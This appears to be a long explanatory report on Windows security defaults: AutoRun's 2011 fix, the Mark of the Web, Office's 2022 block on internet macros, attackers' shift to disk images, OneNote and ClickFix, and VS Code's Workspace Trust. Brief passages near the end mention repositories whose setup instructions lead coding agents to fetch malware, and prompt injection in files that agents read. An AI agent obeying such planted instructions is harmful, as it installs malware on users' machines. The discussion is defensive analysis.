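Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) gives the 59% and 74% figures. The 1.3 million figure and the 68% fall for all versions come from a post by Stewart, quoted in Softpedia (2011). The 68% fall is larger than the fall for XP, possibly because people were replacing XP computers with Windows 7 ones, which would lower the average even if nothing else changed.

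The headline of Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011) uses the best result for any single version, and that figure covers only malware that used AutoRun. Someone who read only the headline would think that infections of every kind had fallen by 82% on both systems. The article gives the figures for the other versions.

These infections on XP don't seem to have been declining before the update arrived. If the May rate was 59% below the 2010 rate and 62% below January's, then January's rate was about 8% higher than the 2010 rate, assuming that both figures cover much the same computers. The Register reports a larger fall, from about 1.8 million infections in June 2010 to a little over 400,000 in May 2011, but that comparison starts from the worst month.

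### Whether the update caused the fall

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes from the same months. Other patches, better antivirus software, or the international effort to clean up Conficker might have helped.

Windows 7 provides a rough comparison group, because it had the safer behavior from the start and didn't need the update. *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* (Faulhaber, Lambert and colleagues, 2011) made this comparison for Rimecud, a malware family that relied heavily on AutoRun. Detections per thousand scans fell by 2.7 on XP Service Pack 3, by 1.3 and 2.2 on the two service packs of Vista, and by only 0.1 on Windows 7. A cause unrelated to the update, such as the arrest of Rimecud's operators, should have reduced detections on Windows 7 too.

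But Windows 7 had less room to improve. Stewart had reported in February that XP users were nearly ten times as likely as Windows 7 users to get one of these infections. The Rimecud comparison gives only the changes, not the starting rates, so a fall of 0.1 might have been large relative to a very low starting rate.

Stewart compared the two systems before the update. In an average month of 2010, Microsoft's antivirus software detected one of these worms for about 13% of its XP users and 9% of its Windows 7 users. Users of the two systems therefore encountered the worms at similar rates, but their infection rates differed nearly tenfold. This is consistent with AutoRun causing the gap, but Windows 7 differed from XP in many other ways, and Stewart warned that causation was hard to prove.

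The spread of other malware is probably the best evidence against a general improvement in security. Faulhaber and colleagues found that several virus and worm families became more common on Windows 7 in the second quarter of 2011, and that most of them also increased on XP and Vista, even though overall infection rates on those two systems fell. Better patching or antivirus software should have reduced those other families as well.

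A Conficker clean-up doesn't explain much either. Microsoft's antivirus products recorded about 1.86 million Conficker detections in the first quarter of 2011 and 1.79 million in the second, a drop of only 4%. These counts include blocked attacks, so they don't measure how many computers still had the worm, but they show no sign of a sudden clean-up. Batchelder and colleagues report that Conficker was still infecting or attacking 1.7 million computers in the last quarter of 2011.

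Computers that never got the update would make a better comparison group than those running Windows 7. The obvious candidates are computers running XP Service Pack 2, which Microsoft no longer supported and so left out of the update, according to Tom's Hardware's *Windows Much Safer After Microsoft Killed Autorun*. The Rimecud comparison doesn't include them, and the removal tool would have been a poor way to study them anyway. It reached people mainly through Windows Update, so its data came mostly from computers whose owners installed updates.

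Even good data on Service Pack 2 would have needed careful interpretation, because these computers were missing every other recent patch too. They would also have benefited from the update without having it, since each PC that escaped infection was one fewer PC copying worms onto USB drives. Computerworld quotes Stewart on an unexpected sign of this, which was that infection attempts also declined on computers that already had antivirus protection. Stewart compared this to an effect of secondhand smoke. Because of this indirect benefit, a comparison with unpatched computers would have made the update look less effective than it was.

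The update probably caused most of the fall in infections, but it is less clear that it removed the worms from people's drives. The removal tool didn't scan for the catch-all Win32/Autorun category, and antivirus detections in that category fell by only 1% between the first and second quarters of 2011. The first quarter includes several weeks after the update, which makes the comparison less exact. A year later, Win32/Autorun was apparently the most common malware in Microsoft's statistics, with a share of 11.3%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Windows XP Has Twice the Infections of Windows 7*. Many drives must still have carried a launcher, even if fewer computers ran it.

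### What still worked from a USB drive

The worms had other ways to spread, so infections didn't fall to zero. eWeek's *Autorun Malware Declined Since Update* (2011) lists network shares, password guessing and old software flaws. Each route's share of infections is hard to estimate. Faulhaber and colleagues attributed 26% of the infections they analyzed from the first half of 2011 to AutoRun on USB drives and 17% to AutoRun on network drives, but they had to divide each family's infections equally among its known routes. For example, they counted 100 Conficker infections as 25 for each of four routes, regardless of how the worm had actually spread.

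One of the flaws suited USB drives well. A malformed shortcut file could make Windows load a malicious program as soon as Windows Explorer displayed the shortcut's icon, so the user only had to view the folder. Researchers discovered the flaw in mid-2010 through Stuxnet, the worm that analysts believe attacked Iran's uranium enrichment program, and Microsoft patched it that August. Malware families that had been using AutoRun then began exploiting the flaw.

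Attacks through this flaw rose sharply in the second quarter of 2011, just after the AutoRun update. Attackers seem to have switched from AutoRun to the flaw, much as they turned to other file types after Office began blocking internet macros in 2022. However, some of these families had started using the flaw before the update, and the attack totals overstate how many computers were attacked, because each one reported an average of eight attacks. Unlike AutoRun, the flaw was an ordinary bug, and computers with the August patch were safe from it.

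Schneier (2011), in *Yet Another "People Plug in Strange USB Sticks" Story*, argued that people who plug in a stray USB stick are using it as intended, and that the fault lay with an operating system that would run programs from it automatically. The February update had largely fixed that fault, but no patch could stop users from running malware themselves by double-clicking what looked like their own folder. IT Business Edge's *Old Malware Problem Resurfaces* describes malware that hid the real files and folders on a USB drive and replaced them with copies of itself, disguised to look like them. It also added a folder called "passwords" to tempt curious users.

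## How Office came to block internet macros by default, 2022

Office gained a block on macros in files from the internet in 2016, but home users and small firms without an administrator could turn it on only by editing the registry or finding the setting in a policy editor, as Ducklin points out in *Office macro security*. In 2022 Microsoft made the block the default in Office for Windows, turned it off after a few weeks without telling anyone, and restored it in late July. Office relies on the Mark of the Web to recognize files from the internet, and much of the trouble that summer came from files that Windows had misclassified.

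### What the Mark of the Web records

The mark is a few lines of plain text attached to a file. On NTFS, the usual file system for Windows disks, a file can have extra streams of data that don't show when someone opens the file or its folder. One of these streams, Zone.Identifier, holds the number of the zone the file came from. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, 0 means the computer itself, 1 the local intranet, 2 trusted sites, 3 the internet and 4 restricted sites. By default, only files from zones 3 and 4 get a mark.

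For years the mark recorded only the zone. Eric Lawrence of Microsoft explains on the blog text/plain (2016) that this was mostly for privacy. Saved web pages had their own version of the mark that included the web address, and attackers had used Google to find pages whose addresses contained usernames and passwords. Microsoft later decided that the extra information was worth the risk, and since Windows 10 the mark can also include the address of the file and of the page that linked to it. Browsers leave the address out in private mode, according to *Mark of the Web* (Stevens, 2025).

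The program that downloads a file has to make sure the file is marked, usually by calling a Windows function. Most browsers and mail programs do this, but not always. For a few years Firefox didn't mark a download if the user chose Open instead of Save, and Outlook 2010 didn't mark an attachment that the user dragged into a folder. Files downloaded by a script or by curl, a command-line tool, may have no mark at all. This is a large gap for software developers, who often download code from the command line.

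Lawrence calls the mark "valuable, but fragile". It survives copying from one NTFS disk to another, but not to a USB stick formatted with FAT32, an older file system that can't store extra streams. It can also disappear when someone unpacks an archive such as a ZIP file, because the unpacking program has to copy the mark from the archive to each file inside. Windows Explorer did this when Lawrence tested it, but the popular 7-Zip didn't do it reliably. Version 22.0 of 7-Zip added the feature but left it off by default, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *7-Zip & MoW*. In early 2025, 7-Zip and Alzip, another unpacking program, were still releasing patches to keep the mark on files from archives inside other archives, according to *Trust Propagation Failure in the Recursive-Execution Path of Nested Archives* (2026). Attackers exploited such gaps after 2022.

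Windows also checks where a file is now. text/plain's *Mark-of-the-Web* (2022) explains that a file on a network share never counts as local, even if it has no mark. If a file on a trusted share has an internet mark, Windows must treat it as coming from the internet. But a mark that gives a remote file's zone as 0 doesn't make it local, because otherwise an attacker could put that mark on a malicious file.

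### How Office decides whether a macro runs

Microsoft describes the checks that Office makes when someone opens a marked file containing macros:

1. If the file is in a Trusted Location, the macros run and Office ignores the mark.
2. If the macros have a digital signature and the computer has the matching certificate from a Trusted Publisher, they run.
3. If an administrator has set a policy on macros, Office follows it, whether it allows them or blocks them.
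4. If there is no policy but the user pressed Enable Content for this file before the 2022 change, the macros still run.
5. Otherwise Office blocks the macros and shows a red banner headed "Security Risk", with a Learn More button.

Only the last step was new. Before 2022, Office showed the yellow bar with the Enable Content button at that point, and it still does for files without a mark.

Office checks for a trusted folder or signature before it applies the policy, so either one works as an exception even in a company that blocks all other internet macros. In versions that customers buy once, such as Office 2019, Office also checks first for an earlier click on Enable Content, so an old click can apparently override the policy. Excel add-ins follow stricter rules, and since 2016 a trusted signature hasn't been enough to run one that has the mark.

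### The same workbook by two routes

Suppose a stranger emails an accounts clerk an Excel workbook with an unsigned macro. The clerk saves it to the Downloads folder, and Outlook makes sure it gets an internet mark. When the clerk opens it, Excel starts in Protected View, the isolated mode introduced in Office 2010. The clerk clicks Enable Editing, and Excel checks whether to allow the macro. Downloads isn't a Trusted Location, the macro has no signature, the company has set no policy and the clerk has never opened the file before, so Excel blocks the macro and shows the red banner. To run the macro, the clerk would have to leave Excel, find the file in Windows Explorer, open its Properties dialog, tick the Unblock box and reopen the workbook.

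Suppose the clerk copies the workbook to a FAT32 USB stick and gives it to a colleague. The mark is lost in the copy, and moving the file onto the colleague's NTFS disk doesn't restore it. Excel's checks give the same results as before, except that it finds no mark, so it shows the yellow bar, and one click on Enable Content runs the stranger's macro.

So the mark describes how a file reached the computer, which is only a rough guide to who wrote it. The clerk's own workbook can also get an internet mark if the clerk uses a browser to download it from the company's SharePoint site and Windows puts that site in the internet zone.

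It is harder to predict whether attachments emailed between colleagues will be marked. In the comments under Microsoft's announcement, one customer reported that workbooks from colleagues arrived without a mark but gained one if forwarded out of the company and back in. Some recipients of the same message got a marked copy anyway. Microsoft replied that attachments sent within an organization normally have no mark, though Outlook might apply further rules. A virus like Melissa, which mailed itself from a colleague's real account, would therefore often have arrived unmarked, and the recipient would have seen the old button.

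### From the announcement to the first complaints

On February 7, 2022, Microsoft product manager Kellie Eickmeyer announced in *Helping users stay safe* that Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Access and Visio would block internet macros by default. Office on Windows 10 S already did this, according to Microsoft's *Block suspicious macros in Office on Windows 10 S*. The block reached customers who test early releases on April 12. It reached the Current Channel, the default source of Office updates, on June 6, according to The Stack's *Microsoft backtracks on change to block Office macros, despite security concerns*.

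By June 20, a user had asked for help in *Security Risk* (2022), a thread on Microsoft's support forum. Excel had blocked macros in several workbooks that the user had kept on a network drive for quite some time without trouble. The fix on the Learn More page was to tick the Unblock box, but the files had none. Excel would not accept the drive as a Trusted Location, and when the user added it by editing the registry, Excel still blocked the macros. Copying a file to the PC solved the problem, but the files had to stay on the network. Four days later, another user wrote that the block had stopped all work on a project with an approaching deadline.

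The likely explanation is the rule about locations. Windows can place a network share in the internet zone when people reach it through a numeric IP address instead of a server name, and Office then blocks macros because of where the file is. The file may have no mark to remove, and Microsoft now warns on its page that ticking Unblock has no effect on a share in the internet zone. One person on the forum solved the problem by adding the storage device's address to the list of local intranet sites, which is a Windows setting rather than an Office one.

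Cloud storage caused similar trouble. Ducklin explains that many organizations treated SharePoint and OneDrive as internal servers, but the servers had external names and the organizations hadn't told Windows which ones to trust. Software suppliers were worried too. On June 30, the owner of one supplier wrote to Microsoft about the effect on clients in a forum post (akountourides, 2022, *The issue with blocking internet macros by default in Office!*). Angela Robertson of Microsoft replied the next day that she had passed the comments to the team.

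### The unannounced rollback

Microsoft had apparently begun to remove the block by then. A news report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Rolls Back Blocking Office VBA Macros By Default* dates the reversal to June 30. The report describes the June release as only planned, but the forum complaints show that the block had already reached users.

Customers found out about the change by accident. Vince Hardwick, whose company supplies a toolkit built on macros, was preparing a YouTube video about the new red banner and couldn't make it appear. BornCity's *Microsoft does not want to block macros in Office by default* (2022) reprints the comment he left under Microsoft's announcement. He had downloaded a test workbook from cloud storage and from SharePoint, emailed it to himself, and tried an unfamiliar workbook from the internet. Each time he got the old Enable Content button. He wondered whether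 Microsoft's antivirus program was interfering.

Robertson confirmed on July 6 that a rollback had started because of feedback, and apologized that it had begun before any notice went out, according to The Hacker News (2022). Microsoft notified administrators the next day, according to a copy of its messages (Microsoft, 2022). If the June 30 date is right, some companies believed for about a week that Office would block internet macros, although users could again enable them with a click.

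The rollback dismayed security specialists. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft researcher, had said in February that macros accounted for about a quarter of ransomware break-ins. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the rollback "a terrible idea". She had seen many campaigns use macros against civil society groups. Hardwick was annoyed because his company had just paid for a certificate to sign its macros and now didn't know which rule to prepare for. The next commenter was pleased, and predicted that small and mid-sized businesses would "implode" if Microsoft enforced the block as it stood.

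### What changed before the restart

Microsoft said on July 20 that it would resume the rollout, and the block returned to the Current Channel on July 27. On October 11, 2022, and January 10, 2023, it reached the slower channels that large organizations use.

Microsoft's notice mentioned better documentation but no change to the block itself. Office Watch's *Inside the Office VBA/Mark of the Web changes* compared the old and new versions of the administrators' page and found that Microsoft had added about a thousand words. Most were in a table listing ways to allow macros in different situations, such as a file on SharePoint or a template on a network drive. Microsoft had also added that Office might block files on an intranet share if people reached it by IP address, the problem users had been reporting in June.

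Office Watch argues that none of this justified suspending the block, because Microsoft could have rewritten the pages while leaving it on. That seems right for the software itself. But in June the official instructions had told people to look for a box that wasn't there, and someone who can't open the month's accounts won't wait patiently for a better help page. Microsoft never described the feedback in detail. After the rollout resumed, ThreatDown's *Microsoft appears to be rolling back Office Macro blocking* (2022) still noted how little Microsoft had explained.

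Microsoft's larger mistake was probably blocking macros before it had published detailed advice on network shares and SharePoint. It told administrators in February to evaluate their use of macros, but that advice came only after the block had stopped people's work.

### How it differed from the earlier warnings

Before 2022, macros in files from the internet were already off by default, but users could turn them on with one click. The new banner's only button opened a Microsoft article. According to Check Point Research, readers had to expand a section of that article to find the instructions for unblocking a file. The instructions had four steps, including saving the file to disk and finding the "Unblock" box in its properties.

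An attacker can still put instructions in the document, but the reader has to leave the document and carry them out in Windows. Anyone who clicks Learn More will find Microsoft's *A potentially dangerous macro has been blocked*, which advises against falling for this trick. It asks whether a stranger or a pop-up is encouraging the reader to enable the content, and adds that no legitimate company makes anyone open an Excel file to cancel an order.

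The Unblock box applies to one file, whereas the security setting in Word 2002 applied to every document the user opened afterwards. This made the new default easier to tolerate, since someone who needed the macros in one workbook didn't have to lower the protection against all the others.

Attackers can still trick people despite the extra steps. Check Point Research expected criminals to look for ways around the block, but thought the added cost and trouble might drive some of the less skilled out of business.

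### Why Microsoft could afford to block by default

Most people seldom needed a macro from a stranger. According to Microsoft's help page, nobody needs macros to read or edit an ordinary document. The new rule also didn't affect workbooks people had made on their own computers. Microsoft gives no figure for how many customers depended on macros from the internet, and Ducklin admits there were more than one might have guessed. But the people on the support forum mostly wanted to run macros in their own or their colleagues' files, which Windows had misclassified. Microsoft could keep the rule and help them by explaining how to correct the classification.

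Suppliers like Hardwick's company were harder to satisfy because their customers did need macros from outside. They could sign their macros, but that cost money, and each customer still had to accept the signature. One firm that sells financial models said it had bought a certificate because its clients' IT departments were reluctant to trust its files.

Microsoft had an easier decision with Management Console files, which open administrative tools in Windows. In 2024 attackers were emailing malicious ones. Almost every legitimate file of this type comes with the computer, so Microsoft blocked any that came from the internet and gave users no option to continue, according to text/plain's *Mark-of-the-Web* (2024). Office couldn't go that far because some downloaded macros are useful.

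The block also depended on an existing label, the Mark of the Web, which Lawrence described in December 2022 as old enough to vote, or at least 18 years old. Browsers and mail programs had been adding it to files for years, so nobody had to sort files by hand. Without it, Office would have had to ask the user about each file or block every macro, including those in a company's own spreadsheets. Anyone who wants coding agents to treat a stranger's instructions differently will need a comparable label for text.

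People who needed macros could still use them. Files they had already enabled kept working. An administrator could trust a folder, a publisher or a website, or use a policy to bring back the old prompt while testing the new rule. The commenter had reason to worry about small businesses, which had less control because Microsoft offers these policies only with its enterprise subscription, not its business one.

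Attackers can also exploit every exception. Microsoft warns that if a company trusts its SharePoint site, anyone who can add files there can add macros that the block won't stop. For organizations, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Microsoft Office macro security* ranks turning all macros off first, then allowing those signed by trusted publishers, then allowing those in trusted locations, and letting users decide case by case last.

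People under pressure tend to make their exceptions too broad. In October 2022 a business owner who shared workbooks through OneDrive wrote on a forum that the block had "wiped out" the company's way of working, and that many calls with Microsoft support hadn't helped. The owner eventually got the macros running by removing the long number at the end of a OneDrive web address and making the shortened address a Trusted Location, subfolders included. The number seems to have identified the account, so the exception may have covered other people's OneDrive files. More than 20 readers marked the answer as helpful.

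### What the block covers now

Microsoft's current page lists seven applications. Publisher joined the original five in February 2023 and Project in August 2024. The change applies only on Windows, not to Office for Mac, the phone apps or the web version.

Some files still reach Windows computers without a mark, including those synced through OneDrive and those opened from SharePoint with the Open in Desktop App command. On its help page, Microsoft even suggests saving an emailed file to OneDrive to unblock its macros. For organizations with the enterprise subscription, Microsoft recommends enforcing the block by policy for most users. It also recommends turning macros off without notification for anyone who doesn't need them, much as Dormann had urged in 2016.

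The block still affects people's own documents. In *How to unblock macros that microsoft word has blocked* (March 2026), Weaver described a report whose macros had run the last couple of times he opened it. Word now showed the red banner both on that report and on a blank template. He had tried the suggestions behind the Learn More button, and none worked.

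## What attackers did after macros were blocked, 2022 to 2026

Criminals had already cut back sharply on macros by the time Microsoft restored its block in late July 2022. They switched to disk images and shortcut files, then for a few months to OneNote notebooks. By 2025, many were persuading people to paste malicious commands into their own computers. Several security companies tracked these changes by counting attacks, but it is much harder to find out whether fewer people got infected.

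### When macros began to decline

The email security company Proofpoint found that campaigns with macro documents attached fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. This figure, from *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), is the most widely quoted. A campaign is a set of related malicious emails that Proofpoint's researchers have analyzed by hand, and it counts once however many messages it contains.

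The figure combines VBA macros, which work in all the main Office applications, and XL4 macros, an older kind that only Excel runs. According to Wixey, in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images*, Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would turn XL4 macros off by default, and had done so in Microsoft 365 by February 2022. That same month, Microsoft separately announced that it would block VBA macros from the internet.

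For VBA alone, Proofpoint counted just under 70 campaigns in October 2021 and just over 21 in June 2022, a fall of about 70%, according to Computer Weekly. But October was busier than the average month in 2021. Cybersecurity Dive reports almost 700 VBA campaigns for the whole year, or about 58 a month, and the fall from that average was about 64%.

Ordinary users had the VBA block for only a few weeks of this period, in June, so the decline began well before the rollout, and perhaps before the February announcement too. NTCERT's *Threat Actors Pivot Around Microsoft's Macro-Blocking in Office* (2022), an alert from Pakistan's telecoms regulator, dates the start of the decline to Microsoft's plan for XL4 macros.

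The decline was also uneven. VBA campaigns rose slightly in March and April, just after the announcement, then fell in May and June. Proofpoint could not attribute that rise to any one group. XL4 campaigns jumped in March, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was sending more email. One group can shift a monthly total like this, so the exact month the decline began doesn't mean much.

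Criminals had good reason to switch early because they needed time to test other methods before macros stopped working. The announcements are therefore a plausible cause of the first two-thirds of the decline. But other factors may have contributed, and there was no comparison group like the Windows 7 computers that helped researchers judge the AutoRun update.

The rest of the decline fits better with the rollout, which ended in January 2023. IBM X-Force measured a 93% year-over-year fall in spam carrying malicious VBA documents in 2023, with almost none after late March. It counted emails instead of campaigns, so its figure is a useful check on Proofpoint's. Proofpoint's data also showed almost no macros in early 2023, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft's decision to block macros* (2023). CyberScoop says Microsoft had fully implemented the block by July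 2022, but many large organizations didn't get it until months later.

### Disk images and shortcuts

A disk image is a file, usually with the extension .iso, that holds the contents of a whole disc. Since Windows 8, double-clicking one has made its contents appear as a new DVD drive, as Vumetric's *Microsoft fixes Windows zero-day bug exploited to push malware* (2022) explains. A downloaded disk image had the Mark of the Web, but the files inside it did not.

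Suppose the accounts clerk had received the stranger's workbook inside a disk image. When the clerk opens the image, it appears as a new drive containing the workbook. The workbook has no mark, so Excel runs the macro after one click, as it did for the colleague with the USB stick. The block relied on every file from the internet having the mark, but here only the disk image had it, as could also happen with ZIP and RAR archives.

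Attackers could also avoid Office entirely by putting a program in the disk image, along with a shortcut to start it. A Windows shortcut is a .lnk file that opens something else when a user double-clicks it. Shortcuts are common on the desktop, so they look harmless, but they can also run commands. The new rule in Office didn't affect shortcuts because Office doesn't open them.

Proofpoint published these changes in the number of campaigns between October 2021 and June 2022:

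| Type of attachment | Change in campaigns |
|---|---|
| Documents with macros | Down about 66% |
| ISO disk images | Up over 150% |
| Windows shortcuts | Up 1,675% |
| Containers and shortcuts together | Up nearly 175% |
| HTML files | More than doubled, but still few |

The percentage increase for shortcuts is so large because campaigns rarely used them at the start. If the percentage is exact, the starting count must have been a multiple of four, and a rise from 4 campaigns to 71 would fit. The number of groups is easier to interpret. At least ten of the groups that Proofpoint tracks began using shortcuts after February 2022. Of the 15 groups that used disk images during the period, more than half started after January.

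Proofpoint's researchers had thought criminals might replace macros with XLL files, which are Excel add-ins. Use of these files increased only slightly, and they remained much rarer than disk images or shortcuts.

In November 2022, Microsoft changed Windows so that files inside a disk image received the mark too. The major criminal groups then used disk images much less, according to CyberScoop. The use of shortcuts had peaked in June and September, before the change, so something else must have started their decline. But after the change, a shortcut inside a downloaded disk image also had the mark, so Windows could warn about it.

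### Repaired flaws in the mark

Several flaws, including one exposed by disk images, let files from the internet reach users without a working mark. Sophos' *Microsoft patches 62 vulnerabilities* reports that Microsoft's November 2022 updates fixed two such flaws. Dormann, who had compared Office's macro warnings in 2016, had reported one of the two to Microsoft. Criminals were already using the other to deliver malware, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Patches MotW Zero-Day Exploited for Malware Delivery*. Details of at least one way around the mark had circulated on Twitter since July.

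In January 2023, Microsoft quietly repaired a similar gap that affected OneNote attachments, according to the security company WithSecure, as reported by SecurityWeek.

Each of these was an ordinary bug that a patch could fix. But Microsoft can't patch every program that has to pass on the mark, such as 7-Zip.

### OneNote, from December 2022

OneNote, Microsoft's digital notebook, lets people embed other files in its pages. Proofpoint's *OneNote Documents Increasingly Used to Deliver Malware* (2023) reports six campaigns with malicious notebooks in December 2022 and more than 50 in January. Most of the emails were about ordinary business such as invoices and shipping, though some offered a Christmas bonus, often to people working in education.

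Attackers hid a script or program in a OneNote notebook behind a picture of a button with text such as "Double Click To View File". When the reader double-clicked it, OneNote warned that attachments could be harmful. If the reader clicked OK, the hidden file ran.

Malicious OneNote notebooks avoided the macro block because they didn't need macros and OneNote wasn't among the applications the block covered. Windows also hadn't been applying the Mark of the Web to OneNote documents and their attachments, a gap that researchers had pointed out in 2022, according to SecurityWeek. Proofpoint found that many antivirus programs failed to detect several of the early samples.

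Microsoft had let people click through macro warnings for years, but it removed the same choice for dangerous files embedded in OneNote within about five months of the first campaigns that Proofpoint counted. Microsoft's *OneNote blocks embedded files that have dangerous extensions* describes the change, which began rolling out on May 1, 2023. OneNote now blocks these files from opening. Someone who needs one has to save it to disk and open it from there, where antivirus software may stop it.

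Microsoft could act quickly partly because it already had a list of dangerous file types, which Outlook, Word, Excel and PowerPoint were using, and because few people probably relied on running scripts from inside a OneNote notebook. But the block didn't reach the slowest update channel until January 9, 2024, and it never reached editions sold under volume licenses, such as Office LTSC 2021. Administrators with the enterprise subscription can unblock specific file types.

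### Commands that people paste themselves

ClickFix is a trick in which a web page persuades visitors to run a command on their own computers. The page may claim they need to prove they are human, update their browser or fix an error. It tells them to copy a command and paste it into a terminal or the Run dialog, a small Windows box for starting programs. The command downloads malware, often a program that steals passwords. Netskope Threat Labs' *ClickFix* reports that the company first saw the trick in October 2024.

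The Mark of the Web can't help at the moment the victim pastes the command, because it labels files and the command is only text on the clipboard. Many security tools also treat the command as legitimate, since the user entered it, according to Palmer (2026), in *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique*. (Some malicious repositories use a similar approach on coding agents, with setup instructions that lead the agent to fetch the payload.)

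ClickFix accounted for 47% of the cases in which Microsoft's Defender Experts team saw how attackers first got in, according to The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026). Press reports often give the figure as a share of attacks in general. SC Media, for example, sets it against 35% for phishing and cites Microsoft's 2025 report. Microsoft's incident response team, which investigates break-ins, had a very different mix of cases. Social engineering accounted for 10% of them and phishing for 6%, and the investigators couldn't identify the way in for 20% (Microsoft, 2025). The report's chart doesn't show ClickFix separately, but its share of these cases must have been far below 47%.

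The 2026 figures show that ClickFix is very common. Palmer reports that the security company ReliaQuest found it was the leading method of delivering malware from March to May. ESET (2026), another security company, detected more than twice as much of it in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025. Netskope Threat Labs still ranked it first worldwide on October 30, although detections had fallen 31% from the previous four weeks. The drop may be the start of a decline or just a quiet month. Microsoft (2026) lists ClickFix among the ways attackers exploit people on the web page for its 2026 report, but gives no percentage.

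Apple has tried to stop the trick by having Terminal, the Mac's command-line application, scan pasted commands before they run and warn the user if one might be malicious. Attackers responded by sending people to Script Editor, another Apple application that can run commands. For Windows, ReliaQuest's advice relies largely on organizations training staff not to paste commands and restricting access to the Run dialog. These measures are harder to apply to everyone than blocking a file type, because administrators and developers paste commands all day.

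### Whether attackers merely moved

Disk images and shortcuts became common as macros declined, infections still led to ransomware in 2023, and a newer technique now leads malware delivery. This could suggest that the block achieved little, since victims are no better off if criminals infect just as many people by other means.

The main argument for the block is that it made attacks harder to carry out. TA570, a criminal group associated with the Qakbot malware, had relied almost entirely on macros. Afterwards it used up to six methods in a single month, according to CyberScoop. These included malicious PDFs and HTML smuggling, which hides an encoded malicious file inside a web page or HTML attachment. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* found that criminals were testing many methods and hadn't settled on a reliable one. Computer Weekly (2023) reports Proofpoint's view that a little added friction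 had forced everyone from small-time criminals to experienced ransomware gangs to change how they worked.

Proofpoint took the speed of the changes as a sign that some groups had the time and skill to keep developing new methods. It also noticed that criminals copied one another, so a method one group introduced would turn up in other groups' campaigns weeks or months later. Copying would have made it easier for less skilled attackers to stay active, though Check Point Research had thought the extra work of changing methods might drive some of them out.

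The evidence that blocking macros made things harder for attackers is strongest for 2022 and 2023. Disk images lost much of their usefulness within a year, and OneNote within months. In 2023, Proofpoint found that attackers lacked a reliable common method. Then ClickFix spread, and by 2025 it looked much more like one. The victim has to open another program, paste a command and run it, which is more work than clicking Enable Content. Presumably a smaller share of people go through with this, but the published counts don't measure that share.

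None of these figures is an estimate of total infections. Proofpoint counts campaigns, IBM counts emails, and ESET counts detections, which include attacks its software stopped. Microsoft (2026) says it blocks about 4.7 million new malware files a day and screens 5.2 billion emails, which also measure attempts. Microsoft's incident figures are closer to real break-ins, but they give only the share of each method, and the comparison starts a year after the macro block.

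A fair test of the macro block would need to count stolen accounts as well as infected computers, because many criminals who use email now want passwords more than they want to run a program. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that credential phishing was the main aim of malicious email payloads in that quarter. Someone who types a password into a fake login page may lose an account without any malware reaching the computer.

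The staggered rollout could have provided such a test. Between July 27, 2022, and January 10, 2023, some organizations had the block while others on slower update channels did not. Microsoft could have used its own security data to compare infections and stolen accounts in the two groups, but it does not seem to have published this. The results would have needed careful interpretation, since the slower channels are mostly for large organizations, which tend to have better defenses. Criminals also couldn't easily tell which channel a victim was on, so when they gave up macros, organizations without the block would have benefited too, as computers without the AutoRun update did.

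## Trust prompts in code editors, 2021 to early 2026

Software developers' tools had a version of the macro problem before coding agents existed. Git, which most developers use to copy and track code, avoids it with a strict default. Code editors had no such default, and in late 2025 fake recruiters began exploiting the editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) to infect job applicants' computers.

### What Git leaves out of a clone

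Git has hooks too, much older than the ones in coding agents. A Git hook is a script that Git runs at a set point, such as just before it records a commit. Git normally keeps hooks in the hidden .git folder, next to the repository's local configuration. When a developer clones a repository, Git copies the files and their history but not the original's hooks or local configuration.

If cloning copied the hooks, anyone who published a repository could run commands on the computer of anyone who cloned it. One kind of hook runs at the end of a clone, after Git puts the project's files in place, so its commands would run before the developer had read any of the code. Copying the configuration would also be dangerous, because it can specify programs for Git to run.

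This default causes developers little inconvenience. A team that wants everyone to run the same checks can keep the scripts in an ordinary folder, and each member installs them once. Cloning doesn't copy hooks, so developers never have to answer a prompt about a stranger's hooks. The protection applies only to cloning, though. A project sent as a ZIP archive with the .git folder inside still has its hooks and configuration.

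Git's developers could do this for the files Git itself runs, because they knew which files those were, but not for files that other programs run. For example, VS Code keeps a project's tasks in a folder called .vscode, which Git treats like any other folder, so everyone who clones the repository gets the tasks too.

### One question for the whole folder

Microsoft introduced Workspace Trust in VS Code in mid-2021. According to Visual Studio Magazine (2021), the aim on its roadmap was to let people clone a repository and read the code without anything running that they hadn't authorized. Until then, the editor's developers had added a prompt each time someone found another way for a project to run code. One extension warned about scripts in data notebooks, and the ESLint code-checking extension had its own dialog because it ran as soon as the project loaded. *Workspace Trust* (Dias, 2021)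 compares this to a game of Whack-a-Mole that the VS Code team was losing. Users had to answer several slightly different questions about the same project.

The new dialog asked only whether the user trusted whoever wrote the files in the folder. Dias, who worked on VS Code, reasoned that the editor can't tell whether code is malicious or where it came from, but the user knows where they got it. Office could check for the Mark of the Web, but VS Code had no equivalent for a cloned repository, so it had to rely on users to know where the code came from.

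If the user says no, the folder opens in Restricted Mode. The user can still read and edit the code, but Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust*, the current documentation, lists these limits:

| Feature | In Restricted Mode | The danger |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | Off | Any file an agent reads could contain a prompt injection |
| Terminal | Won't open until the user trusts the folder | Some shells run code from files in the current folder |
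| Tasks | Won't run, or even appear in a list, until the user trusts the folder | A task can run any script |
| Debugging | Won't start until the user trusts the folder | It launches other programs |
| Project settings | VS Code ignores the risky ones | A setting can point to a malicious program |
| Extensions | Off or limited, unless the author has declared support for this mode | Most extensions run code |

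One click on Trust removes all these limits, and VS Code saves the choice. Restricted Mode also can't restrain a malicious extension the user has already installed.

Trusting a folder also means trusting every folder inside it. The 2021 dialog had a checkbox for trusting the parent folder too, because Microsoft had found that developers tend to keep all their code in one place. Dias trusted one folder for code from Microsoft and kept everything else in an untrusted one. This works well for people who sort repositories before they clone them, but someone who clones a stranger's project into the trusted folder never sees the trust prompt. Trusted Locations in Office work similarly, except that Office refuses to trust some risky folders.

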